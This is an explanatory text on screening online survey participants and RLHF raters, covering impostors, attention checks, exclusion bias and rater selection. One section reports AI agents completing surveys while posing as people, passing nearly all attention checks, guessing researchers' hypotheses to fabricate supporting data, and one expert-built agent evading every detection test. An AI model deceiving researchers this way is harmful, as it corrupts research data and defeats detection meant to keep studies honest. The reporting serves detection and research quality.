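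The researchers first gave 1,108 Mechanical Turk workers several surveys with questions on topics including age, sex, religion, pets and possessions. Pay did not depend on the answers. In later studies, open only to the same workers, they announced an eligibility requirement and repeated the question about it. If a worker changed an earlier answer to qualify, they counted that worker as an impostor. In four of the studies, they also asked a comparison group the same question without making it a requirement.

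| Requirement | Met it in the first surveys | Impostors among paid participants | Changed their answer with no requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a dog or a cat | 70% | 24% | – |
| Owns a dog and a cat | 19% | 71% | – |
| Owns a kayak | 7% | 83% | 4% |
| Aged 50 or over | 13% | 43% | 0% |
| Raised Catholic | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Female | 49% | 25% | 0% |

The last column rules out forgetfulness and real changes as the main explanation. For kayaks, the researchers had already left out seven people who said they had recently bought one. Lying could be even more common in ordinary studies, because a consent form warned these workers that the researchers might link their answers across surveys.

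Impostors are most common when the trait is rare, because far more people are in a position to lie. If a share $q$ of workers really qualify, and a share $\lambda$ of the others lie to get in, then

$$\text{share of impostors} = \frac{(1-q)\lambda}{q + (1-q)\lambda}$$

This assumes that both groups are equally likely to open the study. Peer and colleagues' second study provides an estimate of $\lambda$. They told participants about a better-paid future study with an age range that started five to nine years above each participant's own age. Nobody qualified, but 60% on Mechanical Turk, 55% on CloudResearch and 48% on Prolific said they did and wanted to take part. Vetting improved attention far more than honesty. The table shows the result if 48% of unqualified people lie, and if only 10% do.

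| Workers who really qualify | Impostors if 10% of the others lie | Impostors if 48% of the others lie |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 32% |
| 20% | 29% | 66% |
| 10% | 47% | 81% |
| 5% | 66% | 90% |

Impostors can also distort the results in ways that are hard to predict. In a study of fibre supplements for people over 50, the impostors were 33 on average. Only 8% of them said they would buy none of the products, compared with 25% of the people who qualified. Men who posed as women to take a study of phone cases liked pink cases more than the women did, apparently because they were guessing what women want. But people who falsely claimed to be Catholic seem to have given their own views, and agreed less with a statement by the Pope than real Catholics did. Attention checks would miss most of these impostors, since they had to read the questions carefully to keep pretending.

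Sharpe Wessling and colleagues recommend asking about the trait in an earlier survey, before respondents know which answer will be useful, and then showing the main study only to those who qualify. Platforms that filter on stored profile answers, as Prolific does, work in much the same way. When new members are asked whether they own a kayak, a false answer could exclude them from later studies as easily as admit them. If a study announces that it requires kayak owners, people know which false answer would get them in.

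That protection is weaker for questions about whether people own a product or have an illness. More studies probably look for people who answer yes than for people who answer no, so a member who wants more work has a reason to say yes to everything. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues warn that people may do this when a screening survey hides the wanted answer in a list of products.

Honest mistakes and random clicks also matter when a group is small. In the study by Douglas and colleagues, 7% of the Mechanical Turk sample identified as transgender, compared with 0.7% to 2.4% of the other samples, and careless answers may explain much of that gap. If 2% of members have a trait and 1% of the others tick the box by mistake, a third of the people who pass the filter don't have the trait. A requester can reduce this error by repeating the question inside the study, without saying that the trait is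 required, and comparing the answer with the profile.

### What a requester cannot see

CloudResearch described the kinds of evidence it used to approve workers but not the cut-offs, such as how many researchers had to list a worker before it blocked them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because workers learn to recognise attention checks and would learn to meet published rules too. But without the cut-offs, requesters cannot judge whether the rules exclude careful people. A worker could also lose access to studies without ever having a submission rejected.

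Commercial panels are even less transparent. Qualtrics recruited participants for Douglas and colleagues through other platforms but did not say which ones. Cohen and colleagues explain that panel services often ask several suppliers to bid for each study, so two studies bought from the same service may reach different groups of people.

Hauser and colleagues could measure the effect of CloudResearch's vetting because blocked workers were still on Mechanical Turk and willing to take a survey. When Prolific or Connect removes people from its own pool, requesters can no longer recruit them there, and don't know how many were excluded or how their answers would have differed.

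The bias could be large. CloudResearch blocked about 39% of the workers it vetted. If their true opinions on some question differed from those of approved workers by 20 percentage points, excluding them would shift the result by about 8 points. However, Hauser and colleagues believe that most of the blocked workers were inattentive or falsely claimed to live in the United States. Excluding people outside the country can't bias a study of Americans, but excluding inattentive Americans can, because they have opinions even if they didn't read the questions.

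Hidden screening rules are a particular problem for studies that repeat the same questions over time. If a platform tightens its screening between two rounds, the results may change even if nobody's opinions have changed. Requesters who plan to repeat a study should ask the platform what share of applicants and members it removes, and whether it will tell them when the rules change.

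## Checking attention and deciding whom to exclude

Besides any screening the platform does out of sight, a requester can test participants within the study, usually with attention checks, comparisons between related answers, and response times. Each method catches a different kind of carelessness but can also exclude people who were paying attention.

### What each kind of check detects

| Check | Example | Catches | Misses |
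|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer | "Choose 'strongly disagree' on this line" | People who didn't read the line | People who look out for instructions and skim the rest |
| Impossible claim | Having had a fatal heart attack | People who agree with everything | People who always disagree, and lucky guessers |
| Reversed item | "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" | People who agree with everything | People who always pick the midpoint |
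| Repeated item | Two wordings of one statement about phone use | People who click at random | People who always pick the same option |
| Response time | Finishing a 400-word text in 20 seconds | People who can't have read the page | People who leave the page open and then guess |

Morning Consult, a polling company, uses "directed choice" for a question that tells people which answer to pick, and "trap question" for one with only one reasonable answer, such as the impossible claim. Using several kinds of check together helps because careless people have different habits. Someone who always picks the midpoint answers reversed and repeated items consistently, but fails a question that tells them to pick an answer at either end of the scale.

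A single check also lets many guessers through. With four options, a quarter of random clickers pass one check, 6% pass two and under 2% pass three. But a requester who adds checks and demands a perfect score will lose attentive people who slip. If attentive people pass each check 95% of the time and their slips are independent, only 77% of them would pass all five. If the requester forgave one mistake in five, as Douglas and colleagues did in their comparison of platforms, 98% of attentive people would pass, along with fewer than 2% of random clickers.

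Some researchers still rely on one strict check. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life* (2026) asked 509 people recruited through Connect to type a highlighted word, "fiSH", with the same capitalization. The researchers excluded the 69 who got it wrong or left it blank. Someone who read the instruction but typed "fish" out of habit would have failed too. The researchers also asked participants whether to use their data, but this appeal to honesty excluded no one because nobody said no.

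Someone who fails an attention check may still have read other parts of the study. Morning Consult's *Using effective attention checks in surveys* compared checks by measuring how strongly people who passed and people who failed each one reacted to a known framing experiment. People who passed one trap question were among the most attentive, but those who failed it also reacted fairly strongly, so at least some of them must have read the experiment.

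### Who fails

Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2021) point out in *The Generalizability of Online Experiments Conducted During the COVID-19 Pandemic* that attention comes in degrees and can change during a survey. An attention check on the second page is therefore weak evidence of how attentive a respondent is on the twentieth.

Between March and July 2020, Peyton and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans a week through Lucid and ran 33 replications of 12 older survey experiments. Nearly all the effects had the same sign as before, and those that did averaged 73% of their earlier size. The researchers suggest that inattention explains part of the drop, since a measured effect shrinks in proportion to the share of people who ignore the treatment. If the earlier participants were all attentive and nothing else changed, the 27% drop would mean that 27% of the 2020 participants ignored the treatments.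 Other causes probably contributed, since replications often find smaller effects than the original studies. Peyton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the same people had become less attentive or less attentive people had joined. They cite a more direct test by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), who repeated the Asian disease problem and found an effect of about zero among people who had failed an earlier attention check.

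Excluding people who fail attention checks can therefore restore a shrunken effect to full size. It also changes the sample, just as a recruitment filter does, so the same bias formula applies. Berinsky and his co-authors found that passing was correlated with politically relevant characteristics, which limits how far results generalize when a study excludes people who fail.

Age is one likely difference between workers who pass attention checks and those who fail. In the main experiment by Shimoni and Axelrod, Amazon's Masters were much older than the other workers and far more likely to pass all five attention checks. If a researcher had pooled everyone in that experiment and kept only those who passed all five, the Masters' share would have risen from 9% to more than 30%. The average age would have risen from 34.5 to at least 37, assuming that those who passed were typical of their group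 in age.

Arechar and Rand's pandemic samples show a similar pattern, with new recruits who were less attentive as a group and also younger and less often white. These are comparisons between groups, so they don't prove that the younger or non-white workers were the ones who failed the checks. The two easy checks that Stagnaro and colleagues placed at the start of their survey suggest that easy checks may do little harm.

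Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation in which Litman, of CloudResearch, found that many apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little or no English. A check that hides an instruction in a long paragraph would keep these workers out of a study of Americans, but it would also exclude Americans who struggle with written English, whose opinions belong in the result.

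### How exclusions can create a false effect

In an experiment, the timing of a check matters as much as its difficulty. Many researchers use a manipulation check, a question after the treatment that tests whether participants noticed or understood it, and then drop those who fail. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that did this. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) reviewed 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. About a quarter dropped participants based on something the treatment could have affected. The share was 46.7% when it included experiments that used such a variable as a statistical control.

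Random assignment works because it makes the two groups alike on average before the treatment. If the treatment affects who passes a later check, the people who remain in the two groups are no longer alike.

Suppose 1,000 people read a short neutral text and another 1,000 read a long argument for a policy. Each group contains 600 patient readers, 70% of whom favour the policy, and 400 hurried readers, 40% of whom favour it. The argument changes nobody's mind. Afterwards everyone answers a question about the text they read, and hurried readers fail it more often when the text is long.

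| | Short text | Long argument |
|---|---|---|
| Patient readers who pass | 600 of 600 | 600 of 600 |
| Hurried readers who pass | 300 of 400 | 150 of 400 |
| Support among everyone | 58% | 58% |
| Support among those who pass | 60% | 64% |

If a researcher drops everyone who failed the attention check, the argument will appear to have raised support by 4 points, even though it had no effect. Recruiting more people makes the mistake harder to spot, because with 4,000 people in each group the false effect would be highly statistically significant.

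Montgomery and colleagues express the problem in an equation, which for this example reduces to

$$\text{estimated effect} = \tau + \gamma\,(\bar{u}_T - \bar{u}_C)$$

Here $\tau$ is the true effect, which is zero. The gap in support between hurried and patient readers is $\gamma$, or −30 points. The share of hurried readers among those who remain is $\bar{u}_T$ in the treatment group (150 of 750, or 20%) and $\bar{u}_C$ in the control group (300 of 900, or 33.3%). The bias is −30 × (0.20 − 0.333), which is 4 points. A researcher who never measured patience couldn't calculate this bias or know that it existed.

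The bias can be in either direction and of any size. Montgomery and colleagues imagine a civics class that makes students more interested in politics, and a researcher who compares voting only among students whose interest is low afterwards. The low-interest students who took the class are the ones it failed to interest, while those who didn't take it include many whom it would have interested. The class could therefore appear to reduce voting.

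Excluding people who fail an attention check can bias the result even when both groups fail at the same rate, because different people may fail in each group. Suppose the treatment and control groups each have 500 city people and 500 country people, and 40% of city people and 60% of country people support farm subsidies. The treatment text is about farming, and 200 city people get bored and fail the check. The control text is about city parking, and 200 country people get bored and fail. In each group 80% pass, but support among those who pass is 52.5% in the treatment group and 47.5% in the control group, a false effect of 5 points.

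Aronow and colleagues show how excluding participants affected a 2013 survey experiment that asked Americans whether they would support a nuclear strike on a terrorist weapons laboratory. The text gave nuclear weapons a 90% chance of success and conventional weapons a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the group. The original researchers excluded anyone who couldn't say whether the text had described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective than conventional ones.

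Aronow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,733 Mechanical Turk workers and excluded no one. Support for a strike was practically the same in the 70% and 45% groups, which is stronger evidence against a taboo on nuclear weapons than the original study found. Many of those who failed the check treated the drop from 90% to 70% as a large one. They had apparently read the text but judged the gap differently from the researchers, so the check excluded people for an opinion closely related to the one under study.

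### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is to put the check before the treatment. The treatment then can't affect who passes, so the researcher gets an unbiased estimate of its effect among people who pass. But this group may be narrower than the target population, and some of its members will have stopped paying attention by the time they reach the treatment.

A researcher who has already run a study with a late check should analyse everyone. Random assignment still keeps the groups comparable, although inattentive participants will pull the estimated effect towards zero. In the example of the long argument, analysing everyone correctly shows no effect.

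Reporting results with and without exclusions is good practice when the attention check came first, because readers can see how much the conclusion depends on who was excluded. It doesn't solve the problem with a late check, because if the two results differ, attention might explain the gap or the exclusions might have created it.

Aronow and colleagues also derive upper and lower limits for the effect among people who would pass the check whichever text they read. In the example, 10% fail after the short text and 25% after the long one, so at least 65% would pass after either. Nobody knows which of the people who passed belong to that 65%, so the researcher finds the limits by assuming first that the others who passed were all supporters, and then that they were all opponents. The effect could be anything from −25 to +29 points. Limits this wide don't show whether the argument worked, and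 they would be even wider if fewer people had passed.

Graded measures of attention avoid an all-or-nothing decision about whom to exclude. A researcher can include several checks before the treatment, count how many each person passes, and report the effect at each level. Shimoni and Axelrod similarly analysed their data under three increasingly strict rules, starting with two sums and adding the common-sense statements. If an effect grows steadily with attention, inattention was probably diluting it, but if only people with perfect scores show it, the result may depend on what kind of people they are. The main disadvantage is that each level contains fewer people, so the estimates are less precise.

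For most experiments, it is enough to put a few easy attention checks before the treatment, allow one mistake, and run a second analysis that includes everyone. In an opinion survey, letting people who fail a check reread the question and try again may recover some answers that exclusion would lose.

### Answers written with AI

Researchers designed these checks to detect people who weren't reading. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) argues that they work for human error but not for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can follow complex instructions. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) distinguish between participants who get AI help with some answers and those who hand over the entire study. Both groups can pass attention checks, but they need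 different remedies.

The best-known estimate of AI help comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), which concluded that 33–46% of the workers on one task had used a language model. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words, and had 46 summaries after removing duplicates.

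To identify the AI-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, using human summaries from before ChatGPT existed and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test texts correctly, or 97% when the abstract was not in its training data. It rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely AI than human, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be AI. The range of 33–46% reflects these two cut-offs and does not account for sampling error. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

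The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labeled 10 as AI. These results support the estimate for this task, but the researchers chose the task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so the estimate doesn't apply to multiple-choice surveys.

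In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a larger follow-up on Prolific, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). They gave 168 people the same task and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written, a rate similar to the earlier study's. They then tested ways of preventing this on another 720 people. The estimate was 27.6% with no precautions, and fell to 15.9% when they both asked people directly not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Just asking people to use their own words had little effect.

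This follow-up also shows why a requester might never notice AI use. The AI-written summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, so by that measure they were better. They were also much more alike, which is a serious problem if the requester wants to know how people differ. Asking people afterwards isn't reliable either, since only 11 of the 31 people whom the strictest tests identified as AI users admitted it.

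The estimated probability of using AI fell by 0.18 percentage points with each year of age, or about 7 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. Excluding every AI user would therefore have made the sample slightly older.

Later measurements suggest the practice has continued. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents reported using AI for open-ended questions. In a more recent Prolific pilot, Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, but many of the answers read like a chatbot's, including one about not experiencing confusion "in the same way humans do".

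### Automated respondents

Westwood built an AI agent that uses a language model to complete whole surveys on its own. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. It also gave consistent answers about an invented life and correctly handled the reversed items in personality questionnaires. Coherent answers and a perfect score on the checks in the table above therefore no longer prove that a respondent is human.

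An agent can also damage an experiment differently from an inattentive person. Westwood found that the agent could work out what a researcher hoped to find and produce data that supported it, so agents could create effects that don't exist in people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, illustrate the same worry for opinion surveys with shampoo, which an agent can discuss at length without having used it.

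Westwood demonstrated what an agent can do once it reaches a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this is much easier than joining a platform, building a credible history and taking part repeatedly without being caught. The distinction is important, although one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Two newer studies measured how common AI agents are in survey responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one of them, which Prolific funded. Prolific also built the detection tool, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, worse than those real chatbots gave on the same survey, so the researchers think most came from old-fashioned scripts. Westwood, who declined to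 take part, objected that outsiders can't check the tool.

For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested 211 people in person and published their materials. They kept five of their 12 tests for AI because those five caught many ordinary agents and almost no humans. Some of the other tests were too hard for people, who would have been mistaken for AI. The table shows the share of participants who failed at least one of the five tests they kept.

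| Source | Participants | Failed an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are too small to rank the sources precisely. The true figure for Cint Theorem, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person, while Mechanical Turk, in its last months, was far worse than every other source.

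These rates are also much higher than the 1% in the study that Prolific funded. Some of the gap comes from false alarms, and some probably comes from people who broke the rules without using an agent, for example by looking up answers. The Prolific-funded study also recruited people with high approval ratings.

Agents could also have gone undetected. The five tests caught every agent that outside experts designed without knowing the tests. One expert who knew them all built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Using it would lose money now, though the cost could fall quickly. The tests may also miss people who use AI for only some of their answers, which the summary studies suggest is common in writing tasks.

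### What this does to approval records

Approval ratings already revealed little about careless work, because requesters rarely rejected it. AI use makes the ratings even less informative, because requesters who do read submissions may prefer the AI-written ones. In the summary task, a requester who judged summaries by how much essential information they kept would have favoured workers who used AI.

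Strict attention checks can have the same effect. Suppose each study contains one check and requesters reject everyone who fails it. A careful person who fails one check in 50 will have an approval rating of 98%, while an agent that passes 99.8% of checks will have a rating of 99.8%. A 99% threshold would then exclude the person and admit the agent. Requiring a minimum number of completed studies wouldn't help, because an agent can complete many studies without getting tired.

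The study that Prolific funded suggests that this happens in practice. It used participants with high approval ratings, and its tool still flagged about 16% of the responses from Mechanical Turk. Some workers may also be using a record that someone else earned, since Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

Platforms have responded mainly by checking accounts instead of answers. Rothschild and colleagues explain that Prolific and CloudResearch track each participant's identity, device and behaviour across studies, and look for unusual patterns in the whole pool. Prolific also checks identity documents. *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025), by the survey company Verasight, describes checks on members' phone numbers and public records.

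Such measures make it harder for one person to run hundreds of accounts, but are weaker against a real member who proves their identity and then lets an agent do the work. Zhang and colleagues examined enrolment on the platforms with low failure rates and concluded that launching many agents there seems infeasible. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently tested the platforms' defences against deliberate attack.

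### Excluding suspected AI answers

A requester who excludes people for failing an AI test adds another filter with the same risks as the others. On Prolific, 12 of Zhang and colleagues' 200 participants failed. If real people online fail as often as those tested in person, about five of the 12 were genuine. Losing five participants does little harm to the study, but losing pay or an account can seriously harm a worker, so a single failed test is a better reason to leave someone out of the analysis than to reject their work.

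The exclusions can also bias results about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 among those who passed. Excluding those who failed brought the Mechanical Turk average close to that of the people tested in person, which suggests that many of the high ratings came from agents. But some may have come from real people who used AI and saw nothing wrong with it, and excluding them would make the public look more opposed to AI than it is.

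If a long or tedious treatment leads more people to use a chatbot, excluding them afterwards leaves two groups that are no longer alike, as happens with a late attention check. It is safer to test for AI use before the treatment and analyse everyone who passes.

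## Selecting the people who rate AI outputs

AI developers who recruit crowdworkers as raters usually start with the same filters as survey researchers, then add a qualification test. *Nano* (2022), a study of steering a language model with small amounts of human feedback, recruited Mechanical Turk workers in English-speaking countries who had Masters status, an approval rating of at least 90% and at least 50 approved tasks. The last two conditions probably excluded almost no Masters. The researchers then selected workers who did well on examples with known labels and paid them two cents a label. They estimated that this came to $9.60 an hour, which implies 7.5 seconds per label.

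For *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), researchers required workers to have 5,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rating, then held a qualification round on 600 machine-written texts. Three workers judged each text, and one of the researchers did 17 of the tasks to provide reference answers. To qualify, a worker had to finish at least five tasks, disagree significantly with other workers at most 20% of the time, stay within one point of the researcher's ratings, and appear to have read the instructions. Fifty-six workers qualified, but some may have done few or none of the researcher's 17 tasks, in which case they qualified mainly by agreeing with other workers.

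In selection by agreement, a developer keeps candidates whose answers match the designers' or the majority's. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains models on people's preferences), lists agreement with other raters and with experts as the two standard criteria for screening raters.

### OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3, to follow instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers, so they gave candidates a four-part test.

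Candidates flagged prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared these flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this self-assessment to assemble a team that could together cover many groups.

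The researchers looked for 75% agreement on each of the first two parts and a score of 6 on the third, but they treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively. Some leniency was sensible because researchers on an earlier project about summaries had agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a strict 75% rule could exclude people who agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with each other. A short test also measures agreement imprecisely. On a test of 50 comparisons, a candidate whose long-run agreement rate is 80% has about a one-in-five chance of falling below 75%, and a candidate whose rate is 70% has about the same chance of passing.

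The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test, and these raters agreed 77.3% of the time. So there is no sign that the test selected raters who agreed more than other contractors would have. The comparison is rough, because the second group produced none of the training data and may have judged easier examples.

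The unscreened raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, which is some evidence that the screened raters' preferences were not unusual. In another check, the researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. Neither check covers people who would never sign up with Upwork or Scale AI.

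Nineteen raters answered a demographic survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis together made up 44%, and Americans 17%. These figures are rough, because each respondent counts for about 5 percentage points and half the team didn't answer.

Most comparisons had only one rater, so the data can't show where the team would have disagreed. The researchers also changed the instructions between stages. They told raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same raters could have given opposite labels to the same pair of answers.

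### Anthropic's raters for its helpful and harmless assistant

For a similar project in the same year, Anthropic invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had Amazon's Masters qualification (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers had tried the general and international pools and found the data considerably worse, though they relied on spot checks rather than a systematic comparison. Workers chatted with an AI model that gave two answers at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one.

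The researchers chose from the workers who were already doing the most work, rather than testing candidates in advance. About 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They guessed that people who wrote well would also be better judges of the model's answers. The workers who impressed them became "select" workers, who regularly got high-priority tasks and could talk to the researchers in a chat channel. The team vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similar way and ended up with about 30 select workers, roughly half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, because they took on more work and had a reason to finish conversations quickly.

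The project collected about 160,000 comparisons, but because so few people made most of them, sampling error remained a problem.

The researchers surveyed both the select workers and the general group of Masters, who mostly did the task of provoking harmful answers.

| | General workers | Select workers |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 115 | 28 |
| Under 35 | 25% | 46% |
| 45 or over | 39% | 11% |
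| White | 82% | 68% |
| University degree | 64% | 71% |
| Women | 52% | 46% |

Only three of the 28 select workers who answered were 45 or over. The age gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the preference for good writing may not have caused it, because half of the select workers came from Upwork, and Masters tended to be older than other Mechanical Turk workers.

Bai and colleagues did not filter workers on agreement. When they later compared workers' choices with their own on about 320 examples, the two matched about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. OpenAI's 73% measures agreement among raters who shared detailed instructions, while Anthropic mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

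The researchers had tried an agreement score, in which workers reviewed each other's conversations, and found it misleading. As conversations became more sophisticated, it got harder to choose between the two answers, so workers who raised difficult topics often scored lower. A developer who excluded everyone with a low score would have lost some of the people asking the most demanding questions. The team also found little connection between how well workers reviewed conversations and how well they wrote them. This casts some doubt on the guess that good writers are better judges, although the review scores were themselves unreliable.

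### From 200 workers to eight

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tried to find Mechanical Turk workers who would agree with each other when judging document summaries. They admitted only people in the United States with an approval rating of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks, then tested them in stages.

| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Met the platform filters and took the qualification test | 200 |
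| Passed its attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake on the test | 26 |
| Finished ten further tasks | 12 |
| Finished the main job within a week | 8 |

The qualification test taught workers six criteria, such as whether a summary is grammatical and whether everything in it appears in the original document. Workers then answered yes or no on each criterion for three summaries, and the researchers compared the answers with their own. In the ten further tasks, workers rated how well summaries captured the most important information. Anyone who finished these tasks passed, so this stage selected for persistence. It may also have selected for people without better-paid work, since the researchers' figures put pay at $2 an hour for the qualification test and $7.50 for the further tasks.

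One of the 12 who finished had often submitted ratings in less time than most people need to read the document. Agreement was higher without this person's ratings, so checking agreement helped identify careless work that two rounds of testing had missed.

In the main task, workers compared pairs of summaries and rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.534 for the eight workers who finished the task, and 0.080 for another 276 workers who had met the platform filters but taken no test. This low agreement, together with the 31% of the original 200 workers who failed an attention check, is strong evidence that even a 99% approval rate and 1,000 past tasks didn't identify good raters. Eight workers recruited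 through CloudResearch had nearly as high an alpha as the first eight, 0.513, but cost $31 each instead of $27.

The researchers then chose 50 questions at random and compared the workers' median ratings with those of experts. The rank correlation for the eight workers was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which allows for a strong relationship in either direction. Fifty independent questions would normally give an interval closer to −0.25 to 0.31, so it is unclear how uncertain the estimate is. The study therefore gives no evidence that the remaining workers were accurate. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.83.

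On one question, the workers agreed on an answer that was plainly wrong. The question was whether a summary about a chief executive who rarely speaks in public contained all the information in a second summary, which consisted of the sentence "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts' median rating was 1, while the median was 5 among both the eight workers and the CloudResearch group.

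### Skill or like-mindedness

On a factual question, agreement with other raters is usually a sign of skill, because careful people arrive at the same right answer while careless people make different mistakes. Agreement is misleading when people make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues found that their workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Two workers who both failed to test a link would have agreed, and both would have been wrong.

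On a contested question, two people can agree because they have the same tastes. Suppose raters choose between two answers, and each independently picks answer A with probability $p$. The chance that two raters agree is

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If A is the right answer and raters choose it 84% of the time, two raters agree 73% of the time. They agree equally often if neither answer is right, everyone reads carefully, and 84% of people prefer A. In the first case the disagreement comes from mistakes that a developer should want to remove, while in the second it comes from the 16% of people who prefer the other answer.

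A filter based on agreement with the majority can exclude careful raters with minority tastes as well as careless raters. Suppose 100 candidates judge 20 pairs of answers, and a developer keeps those who match the majority at least 15 times. In a factual test, 60 candidates are careful and get 95% right, while the other 40 guess. Practically all of the careful candidates pass, along with about one guesser, and the group's accuracy rises from 77% to 94%. In a test of taste, all 100 candidates are careful, but 60 always prefer the shorter answer and 40 always prefer the longer one. The filter excludes all 40. Agreement between raters rises from 65% to 89% in the first test and from 52% to 100% in the second. But in the second test, the only effect is that the data no longer show that some people prefer longer answers.

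To avoid screening out minority tastes, a project can select raters only on questions with known right answers. It can also show candidates some of the same pairs of answers again later, in the opposite order. Candidates who guess or always pick the answer on the left will often change which answer they prefer, while those with an unusual but settled preference will not. Selecting for consistency therefore keeps minority tastes in the sample, though it still excludes people who have no firm view.

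### What developers disclose now

Later documents contain much less about raters than the 2022 papers. *Decoding Alignment* surveyed what five companies had published about six families of models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. It found no further information on how OpenAI hired raters for GPT-4 or its successors. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said it worked with several data-work platforms, which were responsible for engaging and managing the workers. The survey found nothing on rater selection for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

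Meta disclosed more about Llama 2 in 2023, reporting that it tested candidates on reading, writing and how well they followed its guidelines on sensitive topics. These tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Meta also collected about 1.4 million comparisons but did not disclose how many people made them or who they were.

When a developer buys labels from a supplier, both may filter the candidates, and outsiders may know little about either set of filters.

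Some raters now come from pools of specialists, such as those Prolific assembles. Checking credentials makes sense when a question has a right answer that most people can't judge, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe. It is a poor way to find out which tone most users like, because it excludes most users. Developers disclose so little about their raters that outsiders can't easily measure how far the work has moved from general crowdworkers to experts.

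Developers have also replaced some human raters with AI. In Constitutional AI, people write a set of principles and a language model applies them to judge answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that in early studies AI feedback did about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and was much cheaper. According to *Decoding Alignment*, Meta reported that models generated most of the data it used to refine Llama 3 after its initial training.

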